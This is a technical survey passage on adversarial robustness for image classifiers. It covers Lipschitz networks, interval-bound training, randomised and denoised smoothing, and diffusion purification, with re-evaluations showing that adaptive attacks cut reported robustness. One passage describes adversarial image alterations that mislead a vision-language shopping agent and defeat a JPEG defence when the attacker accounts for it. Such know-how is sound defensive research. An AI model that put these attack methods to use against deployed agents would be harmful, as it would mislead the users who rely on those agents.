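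The LipNeXt results suggest that part of the accuracy gap came from networks that were too small or hard to train. When Hu and colleagues enlarged the LipNeXt network further and trained it on the CIFAR datasets without extra data, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell, a sign of overfitting. Adding synthetic images then raised the 256-million-parameter version's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 79.2%, and its clean accuracy from 85.0% to 88.2%. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

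### The harder case of the ℓ∞ norm

The ℓ2 results don't carry over to the usual ℓ∞ budget. Covering every ℓ∞ change of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, which means a margin of about 2.5 instead of 0.2. LipNeXt's certified accuracy drops to 55.8% at only a quarter of that radius.

A designer can instead limit the network directly in the ℓ∞ norm. Each logit can then move by at most ε, so the gap between two logits can move by at most 2ε and the guaranteed radius is M/2. In each layer, the absolute values of the weights entering a unit must add up to at most 1, which is very restrictive for a unit that combines many inputs. If the unit averages them, natural differences between images partly cancel but an attacker's coordinated change doesn't, as with the large stem filters discussed earlier. If it puts all its weight on one value, it keeps that value's full signal but ignores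 the rest of the image.

The choice of activation function matters too. Computing |x| with ReLU again gives a layer-by-layer bound of 2, so the guaranteed radius is half what it should be. GroupSort networks, which sort larger groups of values, can approximate any function that respects the ℓ∞ limit, according to a theorem by Anil and colleagues that Brau and colleagues describe. The weight restriction therefore doesn't rule out a good ℓ∞ classifier in theory, but it can make one difficult to learn.

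### Training with interval bounds

Interval-bound training gives ℓ∞ guarantees without fixing a Lipschitz constant in advance. It follows the whole range of values that an attacker could produce at each layer:

1. Start with the interval from x − ε to x + ε for every input value.
2. At a linear layer, write the intervals as centres c and half-widths r. The new centres are Wc + b, and the new half-widths are |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.
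3. At an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU, apply the function to both ends of each interval.
4. At the output, compare the lowest possible logit of the correct class with the highest possible logit of every other class. If the correct class still wins, the guarantee holds.

The training loss uses these worst-case logits instead of the ordinary ones. Each layer needs only two multiplications, one for the centres and one for the half-widths, so this takes much less computation than a ten-step PGD attack. The method can also take advantage of the particular image. When a unit's whole interval lies below zero for that image, ReLU outputs exactly zero and the attacker can't influence the logits through that unit.

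The interval method can give ranges that are too wide because it doesn't track how values depend on one another. Suppose two units both copy an input that lies between −ε and ε, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always zero, but the interval method gives a range from −2ε to 2ε. Such errors can grow with every layer, so training has to keep the weights small or many units switched off, which makes the network less able to fit the data.

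The five-layer network from 2020 mentioned earlier has 44.73% clean accuracy, 32.24% certified accuracy at 8/255 and 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack. A PreActResNet-18 from the same year, trained with a fast form of adversarial training, has 83.34% clean accuracy and 43.21% under AutoAttack on RobustBench. The five-layer network's guarantee therefore came with 39 points less clean accuracy and 11 points less accuracy under AutoAttack, although part of both differences may come from its smaller size. It is the only network that RobustBench labels as verifiably robust in its CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ table, so the leaderboard is a poor guide to what newer interval methods can achieve.

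## Averaging predictions over noisy copies of the input

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for any network, without the specially built layers that Lipschitz networks rely on. The designer runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and takes the most common answer, which a small enough ℓ2 change to the input cannot alter. The drawback is that a single guarantee can take 100,000 passes through the network.

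### From a vote to a certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from an ordinary classifier f, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to choose after random noise η has shifted every input value:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + η) = c), where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

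Suppose f chooses the leading class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. No change with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter g's answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. Cohen and colleagues simplify this by assuming that all the other votes go to a single rival. Then p_B = 1 − p_A, and writing p for p_A gives R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

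Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certification procedure estimates it:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run f on n new noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above ½, return the candidate and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

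The second step needs new noisy copies because the winning class may have won the first vote partly by luck, and reusing those votes would then overstate its support.

With σ = 0.5 and a lower bound of 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. For comparison, a change of length 1 could move one pixel value by all 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each.

### Why the architecture doesn't matter to the proof

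The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. The noisy copies form a cloud around x, and f assigns at least a share p of that cloud to class A. An attacker who changes the input by δ moves the whole cloud by δ. Cohen and colleagues ask which possible f would then lose the most votes for A.

The answer is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move, A's share of the votes is

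Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other f with the same initial share keeps at least as many votes, so the guarantee holds for every f. The linear case also shows that nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone, although a particular network may be much more robust than its certificate.

The proof does not depend on the network's layers, size or gradients, so the designer can use attention, which is hard to fit into a Lipschitz network. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the same procedure to models that take both images and text. The method is still closely connected to the previous section, because Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the input, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. The noise therefore limits how fast the vote can change, even if the base network has no useful limit of its own.

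A valid guarantee can still be useless if the base classifier can't recognise noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) smoothed an ordinary ResNet-50 without preparing it for noise and certified only 4% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5. Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on noisy images and certified 49%. Architecture therefore affects the result through accuracy under random noise, so the earlier findings about stems and noisy images matter more here than for ordinary attacks.

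### What extra forward passes buy

Even if every noisy copy gets the same answer, the certified radius is limited by the number of copies. With n unanimous votes, the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/n) at 99.9% confidence. For σ = 0.5, this gives:

| Copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
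| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

Going from 1,000 to 100,000 copies takes a hundred times as much computing and makes the radius 55% larger if all the copies agree. If only 90% agree, the same increase raises the radius from about 0.56 to 0.63.

On an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, certifying one image with 100,000 copies took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds for a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Identifying the winning class without certifying a radius is much faster. With 100 copies, each ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier was right 65% of the time and abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, each prediction took 15 seconds, and the classifier was right 69% of the time and abstained on 1% of images.

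The certificate doesn't prevent an attacker from making these quick predictions end in abstentions. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie, so that the classifier keeps abstaining. If the system sends abstentions to a person for review, an attacker could overwhelm the reviewers.

### How much noise to add

The certified radius is proportional to σ, but more noise makes images harder to recognise. The table shows certified accuracy for Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-50 on 500 ImageNet images.

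| σ | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros occur because even a unanimous vote can certify only a limited radius. At σ = 0.25, 100,000 votes for the same class certify a radius of only 0.95. A designer should therefore decide which radius matters before choosing σ, then use about the smallest σ that can certify that radius with some margin.

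### Why smoothing gives small ℓ∞ guarantees

To convert an ℓ2 guarantee to the ℓ∞ norm, its radius is divided by √d, where d is the number of input values. At 224×224 pixels, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes of only a third of one brightness step. Covering the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 takes an ℓ2 radius of about 6.1. With 100,000 copies, that requires a σ of at least 1.6 even if every copy gets the same prediction, and the ResNet-50's clean accuracy is down to 44% at σ = 1.

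Changing the shape of the noise doesn't solve the problem. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider a classifier that depends only on the sum of the input values. As with the linear unit in the first section, random noise moves this sum by only about σ√d, while an attacker who raises every value by ε moves it by εd. The two shifts are equal when ε is about σ/√d. The largest ℓ∞ radius the method can certify for every classifier therefore shrinks like 1/√d for a broad class of noise distributions. Gaussian noise achieves this rate, while uniform noise over a fixed range does worse.

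*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion for any noise distribution. To keep the same ℓ∞ radius, the noise in nearly every pixel must grow with √d, until it overwhelms the image.

Higher resolution doesn't necessarily shrink the ℓ∞ radius, though. If a designer doubles an image's width and height, averaging each 2×2 block halves the noise. Cohen and colleagues show that σ and the ℓ2 radius can then both double without loss of accuracy. Since √d also doubles, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. That radius is still far too small for the usual ℓ∞ budgets, so smoothing by vote shares alone is a poor choice against ℓ∞ attacks.

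### Removing the noise before classification

Training a large classifier on noisy images takes a lot of computing, and users of a commercial image service can't retrain its classifier. Denoised smoothing instead puts a denoiser in front of the existing classifier. The denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added, and the guarantee still holds because the proof treats the denoiser and classifier together as f. Diffusion purification, which tries to remove the attacker's change, has no such proof.

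Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level, partly to make the classifier give the denoised image the same label as the original. This raised an ordinary ResNet-50's certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 4% to 33%. When they trained the denoiser on substitute networks, without access to the classifier's gradients, certified accuracy was 31%. Both are well below the 49% achieved by training the classifier itself on noise.

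Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues did much better in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) with a pretrained diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise of many strengths. A diffusion model multiplies an image by √α before adding noise with variance 1 − α, where α depends on the step t. To use one for smoothing, the designer finds the step at which (1 − α)/α = σ², multiplies the noisy image by √α and runs the diffusion model once to remove the noise. An ordinary classifier then labels the result.

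For ImageNet, they combined a diffusion model of 552 million parameters with BEiT, a transformer of 305 million parameters that has 88.6% accuracy on its own. They retrained neither model. The table shows certified accuracy on 1,000 images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each.

| σ | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
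| 0.50 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 was 14 points above the best earlier result. At a radius of 3, however, an earlier method did better, with 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suspect that a diffusion model adds false details when an image is very noisy, and that these can make the image look like another class.

Part of the ImageNet gain probably comes from BEiT and its extra training data. These effects were easier to separate on CIFAR-10, where a WideResNet-28-10 trained only on that dataset reached 55.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, and a ViT-B pretrained on a larger dataset reached 63.0%. A little fine-tuning on denoised images raised these figures to 63.8% and 65.5%, removing most of the gap between two very different classifiers. The fine-tuned WideResNet also beat the best earlier result obtained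 without extra data, 60.4%.

Training the denoiser on the full range of noise levels also improved accuracy. At σ = 0.5, an ordinary ViT classified 72.3% of denoised images correctly, compared with 60.1% when the denoiser had trained only at that noise level.

Running the usual series of denoising steps doesn't reliably help. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that the process is slow and accumulates errors. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, a sampler that adds no new noise between steps raised the WideResNet's accuracy at σ = 1 from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times for each noisy copy.

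Even with one step, certification is slow. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system processed 825 noisy images per second on an A100 graphics processor, so 100,000 copies of an image take about two minutes. For ImageNet, they report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. At that rate, 10,000 copies would take about four hours, or about eight minutes if the figure is for a whole batch. "For free" in the paper's title refers to training, and the extra computing happens when the system is used.

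### Adapting the noise and reducing the sampling

The best σ varies from image to image, but if a network chooses it, an attacker could alter the input to change the choice. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the guarantee still holds if σ is constant throughout the certified region. They therefore also smooth the network that chooses σ and certify its choice. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two failure probabilities add up.

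This method takes about 60% more computing than ordinary smoothing and makes each prediction slower. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues report relative improvements of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% over earlier methods with adaptive noise, at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. A relative gain of 20% would raise certified accuracy from 40% to 48%. On ImageNet they report gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1%, probably also relative, at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The method looks useful for a system that must handle both small and large changes.

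Other researchers have tried to cut the number of samples. A designer who needs only a fixed radius can stop early on easy images. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a scheme by Horváth and colleagues that tries 100 copies first, then 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 if needed. Each attempt gets a quarter of the permitted failure probability. With σ = 0.5 and a required radius of 0.5, the first attempt succeeds if at least 96 of the 100 copies agree, so an easy image needs about a thousandth of the usual computing. *RRISE* (2026) describes methods that reuse information when certifying related networks, but it also describes sampling for each input as hard to deploy where latency matters.

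*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing. The method calculates how noise spreads through a linear approximation of the network around the input. Cohen and colleagues' proof needs no such approximation, so a designer should check that the faster certificate accounts for the approximation's error.

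### Choosing between smoothing and a Lipschitz network

Denoised smoothing certifies many more images than LipNeXt, the strongest Lipschitz network in the previous section, at the radii where the two can be compared. The table uses Carlini and colleagues' models for denoised smoothing.

| Dataset | Model | Clean | ℓ2 radius | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 0.42 | 55.8% |
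| CIFAR-10 | Smoothed WideResNet, fine-tuned | 85.9% | 0.5 | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothed ViT, fine-tuned | 91.2% | 0.5 | 65.5% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Smoothed BEiT | 82.8% | 0.5 | 71.1% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 1.0 | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | Smoothed BEiT | 77.1% | 1.0 | 54.3% |

BEiT's pretraining makes the ImageNet comparison uneven. But the smoothed WideResNet and its denoiser used only CIFAR-10 data and still certified more images than LipNeXt, even at a larger radius. Sun and colleagues write that deterministic methods scale poorly to large models, but LipNeXt has since reached 2 billion parameters, so size alone no longer explains the gap.

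If the calculation is correct, the Lipschitz guarantee holds with certainty, while each smoothing certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of giving too large a radius. Across 10,000 images, that could mean about ten wrong certificates. Cohen and colleagues found that correcting for this hardly changed the certified accuracy of a test set, but the chance of error may matter for a single critical decision. A quick smoothed prediction can also return the wrong class up to 0.1% of the time, and an attacker can resubmit an image to get new noise and another chance at an error. More samples and a stricter confidence level reduce both risks.

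Lipschitz networks have an even clearer advantage in latency, since they produce a prediction and its certified radius in one pass. They suit cameras, high-volume filters and other systems that must answer immediately, if small certified radii are enough. Smoothing suits slower decisions about fewer images, such as checking disputed cases, especially when the designer wants to keep an existing classifier. The designer can also certify a test set in advance and use 100 noisy copies for each live prediction, but then won't know the certified radius for any live input.

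## Transforming or cleaning inputs before classification

Many other defences process the input before classification, as denoised smoothing does, but don't offer its guarantee. The designer can put the same processing step in front of any model without retraining the classifier or having access to its weights. The step also isn't tied to one kind of attack, whereas adversarial training mainly protects against attacks under the norm used in training. However, an attacker who knows about the step can take it into account. When testers did this, most of the reported gains shrank, and some disappeared.

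### Compression and quantisation

JPEG compression divides an image into 8×8 blocks and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step, with larger steps at lower quality settings. A small adversarial change disappears if it doesn't push any of these strengths past a rounding boundary. Feature squeezing applies the same idea directly to the pixels, by storing each value with fewer bits or by smoothing the image. A designer can also use it to detect attacks, by checking whether squeezing an image changes the classifier's output.

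Rounding can magnify a change as well as remove it. With three bits per value, there are eight levels, about 36 brightness steps apart. An attacker limited to 8 steps can't change how a value near the middle of its interval is rounded, but can push a value within 8 steps of a boundary across it, which moves the rounded value by about 36 steps. If the values are spread evenly, about 44% of them are that close to one of the seven boundaries (7 × 16/255).

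Rounding also leaves the attacker with a zero gradient, but BPDA gets around this easily. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that JPEG and simple filters change clean images very little, so the identity function is a good substitute for them.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, measured how much an attacker gains from knowing about the defence. They built a shopping agent on Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, and asked it to pick a named product from five on a web page. The attacker could alter the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255, which was visible but left the products recognisable. The defence, JPEG compression at quality 60, reduced accuracy on unattacked pages by 3 points. On 60 attacked pages, the agent chose correctly 40.0% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the compression, but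 only 8.3% when the attacker accounted for it in optimising the alteration. Stronger compression, at quality 10, raised accuracy against the unaware attacker to 68.3% but reduced accuracy on unattacked pages by 7.5 points.

An attacker can weaken the JPEG defense without knowing the exact quality setting. In a second task, the agent answered questions about text in photographs, and the attacker could change every pixel by up to 8/255. With JPEG at quality 20, the agent kept 70.6% accuracy against attacks designed to survive qualities from 60 to 95. Adding one attack designed for qualities from 10 to 95 reduced that to 58.5%. The undefended agent scored 22.8%, so JPEG still helped considerably against an attacker who had prepared for a range of qualities rather than the exact one.

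### Random resizing and other random transformations

A system can apply random transformations to the image, such as resizing, shifting, cropping or adding noise, so that a change tuned to particular pixel positions no longer lines up with the network's filters. An attacker can respond with EOT. In Lin and colleagues' shopping task, the agent with added Gaussian noise kept 39.6% accuracy against an attacker unaware of the noise and 12.1% against one using EOT with only two noise samples per step. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) tested ensembles of transformations with adaptive attacks and found that the ensembles didn't provide the expected robustness.

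A more elaborate version of this idea attracted attention in 2024. Fort and Lakshminarayanan, in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), gave a network several copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise added before and after rescaling. They also attached a small classifier to each of several layers and combined the scores with a rule called CrossMax:

1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores.
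2. For each class, subtract its highest remaining score across the layers.
3. Use the third-highest result for each class as its final score.

The rule is meant to stop an attacker from changing the answer by fooling only one or two layers. The defence needed one pass through the network and no adversarial training, yet its developers claimed more than 90% clean accuracy and 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They also showed that large, unrestricted attacks made an image look like the target class to a person. This seemed to rule out gradient masking, because adversarially trained networks behave the same way.

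In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with the developers' public code and attacked 100 images from each dataset. Each row after the second adds to the attack in the row above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + examples built on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
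| + EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps, more samples and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The biggest drop on CIFAR-10 came from building the adversarial examples with a simple average in place of CrossMax, then testing them on the real defence. CrossMax had therefore been hiding the gradients. The test used only 100 images, so the final CIFAR-10 figure is uncertain by about 6 points either way, which is small compared with the 50-point fall. The retest doesn't cover the developers' strongest models, which also used adversarial training, because the developers had not released them.

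A simple check would have shown that the developers' original evaluation was flawed. The testers modified the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, but the developers' attack found it only 60% of the time. Fort discovered that, in the first version of the testers' own report, a bug had let the changes to images grow to ten times the permitted size. The testers now save the altered images and use a separate program to check them against the original defence.

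### Purification with older generative models

Purification replaces fixed transformations with a generative model that has learned what normal images look like. The model turns a suspicious input into a similar but more typical image. Early versions used autoencoders, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and models that predict an image pixel by pixel. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compared several of these under BPDA with EOT. On CIFAR-10, a pixel-by-pixel purifier had 95% clean accuracy but 9% robust accuracy. When the task was detecting glasses in photographs of faces, an autoencoder scored 0% under attack, and purifiers based on GANs scored between 10.8% and 75%.

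Purifiers that use energy-based models had much better reported results, but at least one is probably far weaker than reported. An energy-based model gives each image an energy, which is low for typical images, and the purifier moves the input towards lower energy in many small, noisy steps. One purifier with 1,500 steps had a reported robust accuracy of 54.9% on CIFAR-10. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) computed exact gradients through all the steps and reduced accuracy to 6.08%. They attacked a version they had retrained with a smooth activation function, but BPDA had given similar results for both versions, so the original is probably just as weak.

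### How diffusion purification works

Nie and colleagues used a diffusion model in a defence called DiffPure. It has two stages:

1. Scale the input and add Gaussian noise, as in denoised smoothing with a diffusion model, up to a chosen time t* between 0 and 1. A larger t* means more noise.
2. Run the diffusion model backwards from t* to 0, removing a little noise at each step, and pass the result to the classifier.

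For CIFAR-10 they used t* = 0.1, or about 100 of the model's 1,000 steps. At that point the noise has a standard deviation of roughly 43 brightness levels relative to the image, which should drown out the changes made by an attacker limited to 8 levels per value.

Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise never makes the distributions of clean and attacked images less alike, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They also derived a limit, which grows with t*, on how far the purified image can be from the clean original. A designer must therefore add enough noise to hide the attack without losing the object in the picture. Neither result guarantees that any particular image gets the right label. The purifier doesn't usually restore the original image. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, purifiers weaken attacks mainly by smoothing the classifier's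 response to them.

With an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, DiffPure's reported accuracy was 89.02% on clean images and 70.64% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The latter was 5.4 points above the best adversarially trained network of the same size without extra data. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with DiffPure reportedly reached 40.93% at 4/255, 3 points above the best comparable network.

DiffPure also seemed to resist types of attack that adversarial training had not covered. A ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 kept 49.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, 19.2% against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 1, and 4.8% against an attack that bends the image slightly. DiffPure kept 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0%, respectively.

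### Why the sampler is hard to attack

To attack DiffPure properly, a tester needs the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the original input, computed by working backwards through every denoising step. Standard software does this by storing the intermediate values of every step. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that a 2 GB diffusion model for 256×256 images needs up to 25 GB of memory for five steps. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists two further obstacles: gradients that vanish or explode over many steps, and the randomness of the process.

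Testers have tried four ways around the memory problem:

- **BPDA** with the identity function works for JPEG but not for diffusion, which changes even clean images noticeably. In Du and colleagues' tests, DiffPure kept 86.08% accuracy against it.
- **The adjoint method**, which Nie and colleagues used, calculates the gradient by solving a second differential equation. It needs little memory, but numerical errors can make the gradient inaccurate.
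- **A surrogate process** removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so that the whole calculation fits in memory. The gradient is exact for the shorter process and approximate for the real one.
- **Gradient checkpointing** stores only the image after each step and recomputes everything else when needed. It gives the exact gradient of the real process and takes about twice as long as ordinary backpropagation.

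Even with enough memory, the attack takes a lot of computing. With 100 attack steps, 20 random runs per step for EOT and 100 denoising steps per run, a single image requires 200,000 denoising steps, and checkpointing repeats them all. Du and colleagues write that such an attack can take several days. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a limited attack on a diffusion purifier took two days on two A100 graphics processors. This is why most of the tests use only about 500 images.

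### How DiffPure's scores changed

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) attacked DiffPure using PGD with EOT, changing only how they computed the gradient. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint method but 46.84% with a surrogate process. AutoAttack was a weaker test than PGD here, so Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT for diffusion purifiers. *ADBM* (2024) later used checkpointing, as did Du and colleagues. All the results below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

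| Tested by | Gradient | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | adjoint | AutoAttack | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | adjoint | PGD | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | surrogate | AutoAttack | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | surrogate | PGD | 46.84% |
| *ADBM* | exact | PGD | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues | exact | Auto-PGD | 42.75% |

A score near 45% on about 500 images has a margin of error of about ±4 points, so the last three results are consistent with one another. DiffPure's true robust accuracy is therefore probably no higher than the mid-40s. That is far above the 0% of an undefended network, but more than 20 points below the 67.73% of the best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10.

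When Nie and colleagues removed noise without adding any randomness along the way, robust accuracy was only 39.86%. Much of the random version's apparent advantage probably came from a weaker attack on it.

Other diffusion purifiers lost even more. GDMP's accuracy under attack fell from 75.59%, which its developers measured using BPDA, to 24.06% in Lee and Kim's tests. On ImageNet, Du and colleagues reduced DiffPure's accuracy with a ResNet-50 from the reported 40.93% to 22%, though they tested only 100 images. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 keeps about 35%.

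The results for small ℓ2 changes held up much better when retested. At a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues reported 78.58%, Lee and Kim measured 79.45%, and Du and colleagues measured 77.65% with exact gradients. So the claim that purification works across norms may be partly right, although this budget is half the one Nie and colleagues used in their comparison of unfamiliar attacks.

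Attacks outside the usual norms can defeat purification completely. DiffBreak makes broad, smooth changes that stay close to the statistics of natural images, so a denoiser is unlikely to remove them. *TARO* (2026) reports that this attack reduced the accuracy of both a version of DiffPure and a one-step purifier to 0.0%. The attack has no norm limit, so this result isn't comparable with the scores in the table. *TARO* also describes a new purifier that does much better against the same attack, but that result comes from its developers' own tests.

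### Whether a lucky answer counts as a successful attack

Robust accuracy is hard to define for any randomised model, including a random purifier. One problem is that a tester who stops at the first wrong answer may count an unlucky draw of noise as a successful attack. Du and colleagues purify each image 50 times and combine the results. With this procedure, DiffPure's accuracy on adversarial examples from *DiffAttack* was 61.57%, compared with the 46.88% reported in the original study.

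The right measure of accuracy depends on how people use the system. If an altered image fools one run in ten, a majority vote over 50 runs will almost always be right. If the system instead uses a single run and lets people resubmit images, an attacker has about a 65% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. A designer who reports the averaged accuracy should therefore also average over runs in the deployed system, and count the extra computing.

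### Time per image and the loss of clean accuracy

DiffPure took 10.56 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a V100 graphics processor, compared with 0.055 seconds for the classifier alone. It took 17.14 seconds per ImageNet image at t* = 0.15. Its developers, Nie and colleagues, concluded that the method was too slow for real-time use.

Running the purifier more than once recovers some of the clean accuracy lost with a single run. In Du and colleagues' tests, the classifier had 95.10% clean accuracy without purification, 89.00% with one run and 93.33% with 50. At Nie and colleagues' speed, 50 runs would take almost nine minutes per image if done one after another.

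Newer purifiers need far fewer steps. Lin and colleagues tested Divide-and-Conquer, which adds more noise to the parts of an image that the model attends to. The usual version, which runs the diffusion network 200 times, took 45.57 seconds per shopping page on an H100 graphics processor. A version that runs the network four times took 1.05 seconds and lost the same 3 points of accuracy on clean inputs. The researchers combined four runs per decision, so each decision takes about four seconds with the faster version.

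This faster version kept 87.5% accuracy against an attacker who didn't know about it, and 57.5% against one who did. It clearly did better than JPEG at the same loss of clean accuracy. But the 57.5% figure comes from an attack that sampled the noise only twice per step, compared with 20 times in the tests of DiffPure. Lin and colleagues describe the figure as an upper bound.

Purification can reduce accuracy much more, or need much more computing, when images are large. Diffusion models often work at 256×256 pixels, and shrinking a photograph to that size can make its text unreadable. On the questions about text, resizing reduced clean accuracy by 35.7 points. Purifying overlapping tiles at the original resolution reduced it by only 4.0 points, but this used a majority vote over 20 runs of 1.41 seconds each. With a single run, the average loss was 10.8 points.

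The diffusion model must also suit the data. Du and colleagues protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with a purifier trained on photographs of food. Clean accuracy was 82.75%, but robust accuracy was 7.65%, compared with 35.48% for the same kind of purifier trained on CIFAR-10. Designers can add purification without retraining their classifier, but they need a good generative model trained on similar images.

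### Defences that adapt to each input

Some defences run an optimisation for each new input, adjusting the image or the network before giving an answer. In principle, this could let them respond to the particular attack. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested a range of these methods and found that none was significantly more robust than an ordinary fixed defence. Some made the underlying network less robust, and the extra optimisation slows classification. The researchers still consider the approach promising, provided developers test it carefully.

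Lee and Kim found the same pattern in two defences that don't use diffusion. The robust accuracy of DISCO, which reconstructs each image with a learned function, fell from 47.18% under BPDA to 0% with direct gradients. A network with the neural-ODE block described earlier had 57.76% robust accuracy when the attack used the adjoint method, an apparent improvement on the 53.69% without the block. With exact gradients its accuracy was 49.28%, so the block had made the network easier to attack.

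Varying the amount of noise by input has also failed to help. SSNI adds more noise to images it rates as more suspicious. In Lin and colleagues' shopping task, it kept 56.7% accuracy against an attacker unaware of the defense, while a fixed noise level with the same clean accuracy kept 75.0%. SSNI hardly increased the noise because it rated the attack's broad, smooth changes as normal content.

### Attackers who can only send queries

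All these results look better for the defender if the attacker can't compute gradients. Nie and colleagues attacked the same CIFAR-10 system with the gradient-free Square Attack. Accuracy was 0.33% without a defence and 85.42% with DiffPure. Against adversarial examples made on the undefended classifier, accuracy with DiffPure was 89.58%. The same defence's accuracy can range from about 43% to 90%, depending on what the attacker knows.

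Ordinary preprocessing can make an attacker who doesn't know about it waste many queries on changes that never reach the classifier. Many systems shrink an image to 256×256 pixels and then keep only the central 224×224. This discards 23% of the pixels, so changing them has no effect. Shrinking a 1,024×1,024 photograph to 224×224 cuts the number of pixels by more than 95%, and most small random changes average out.

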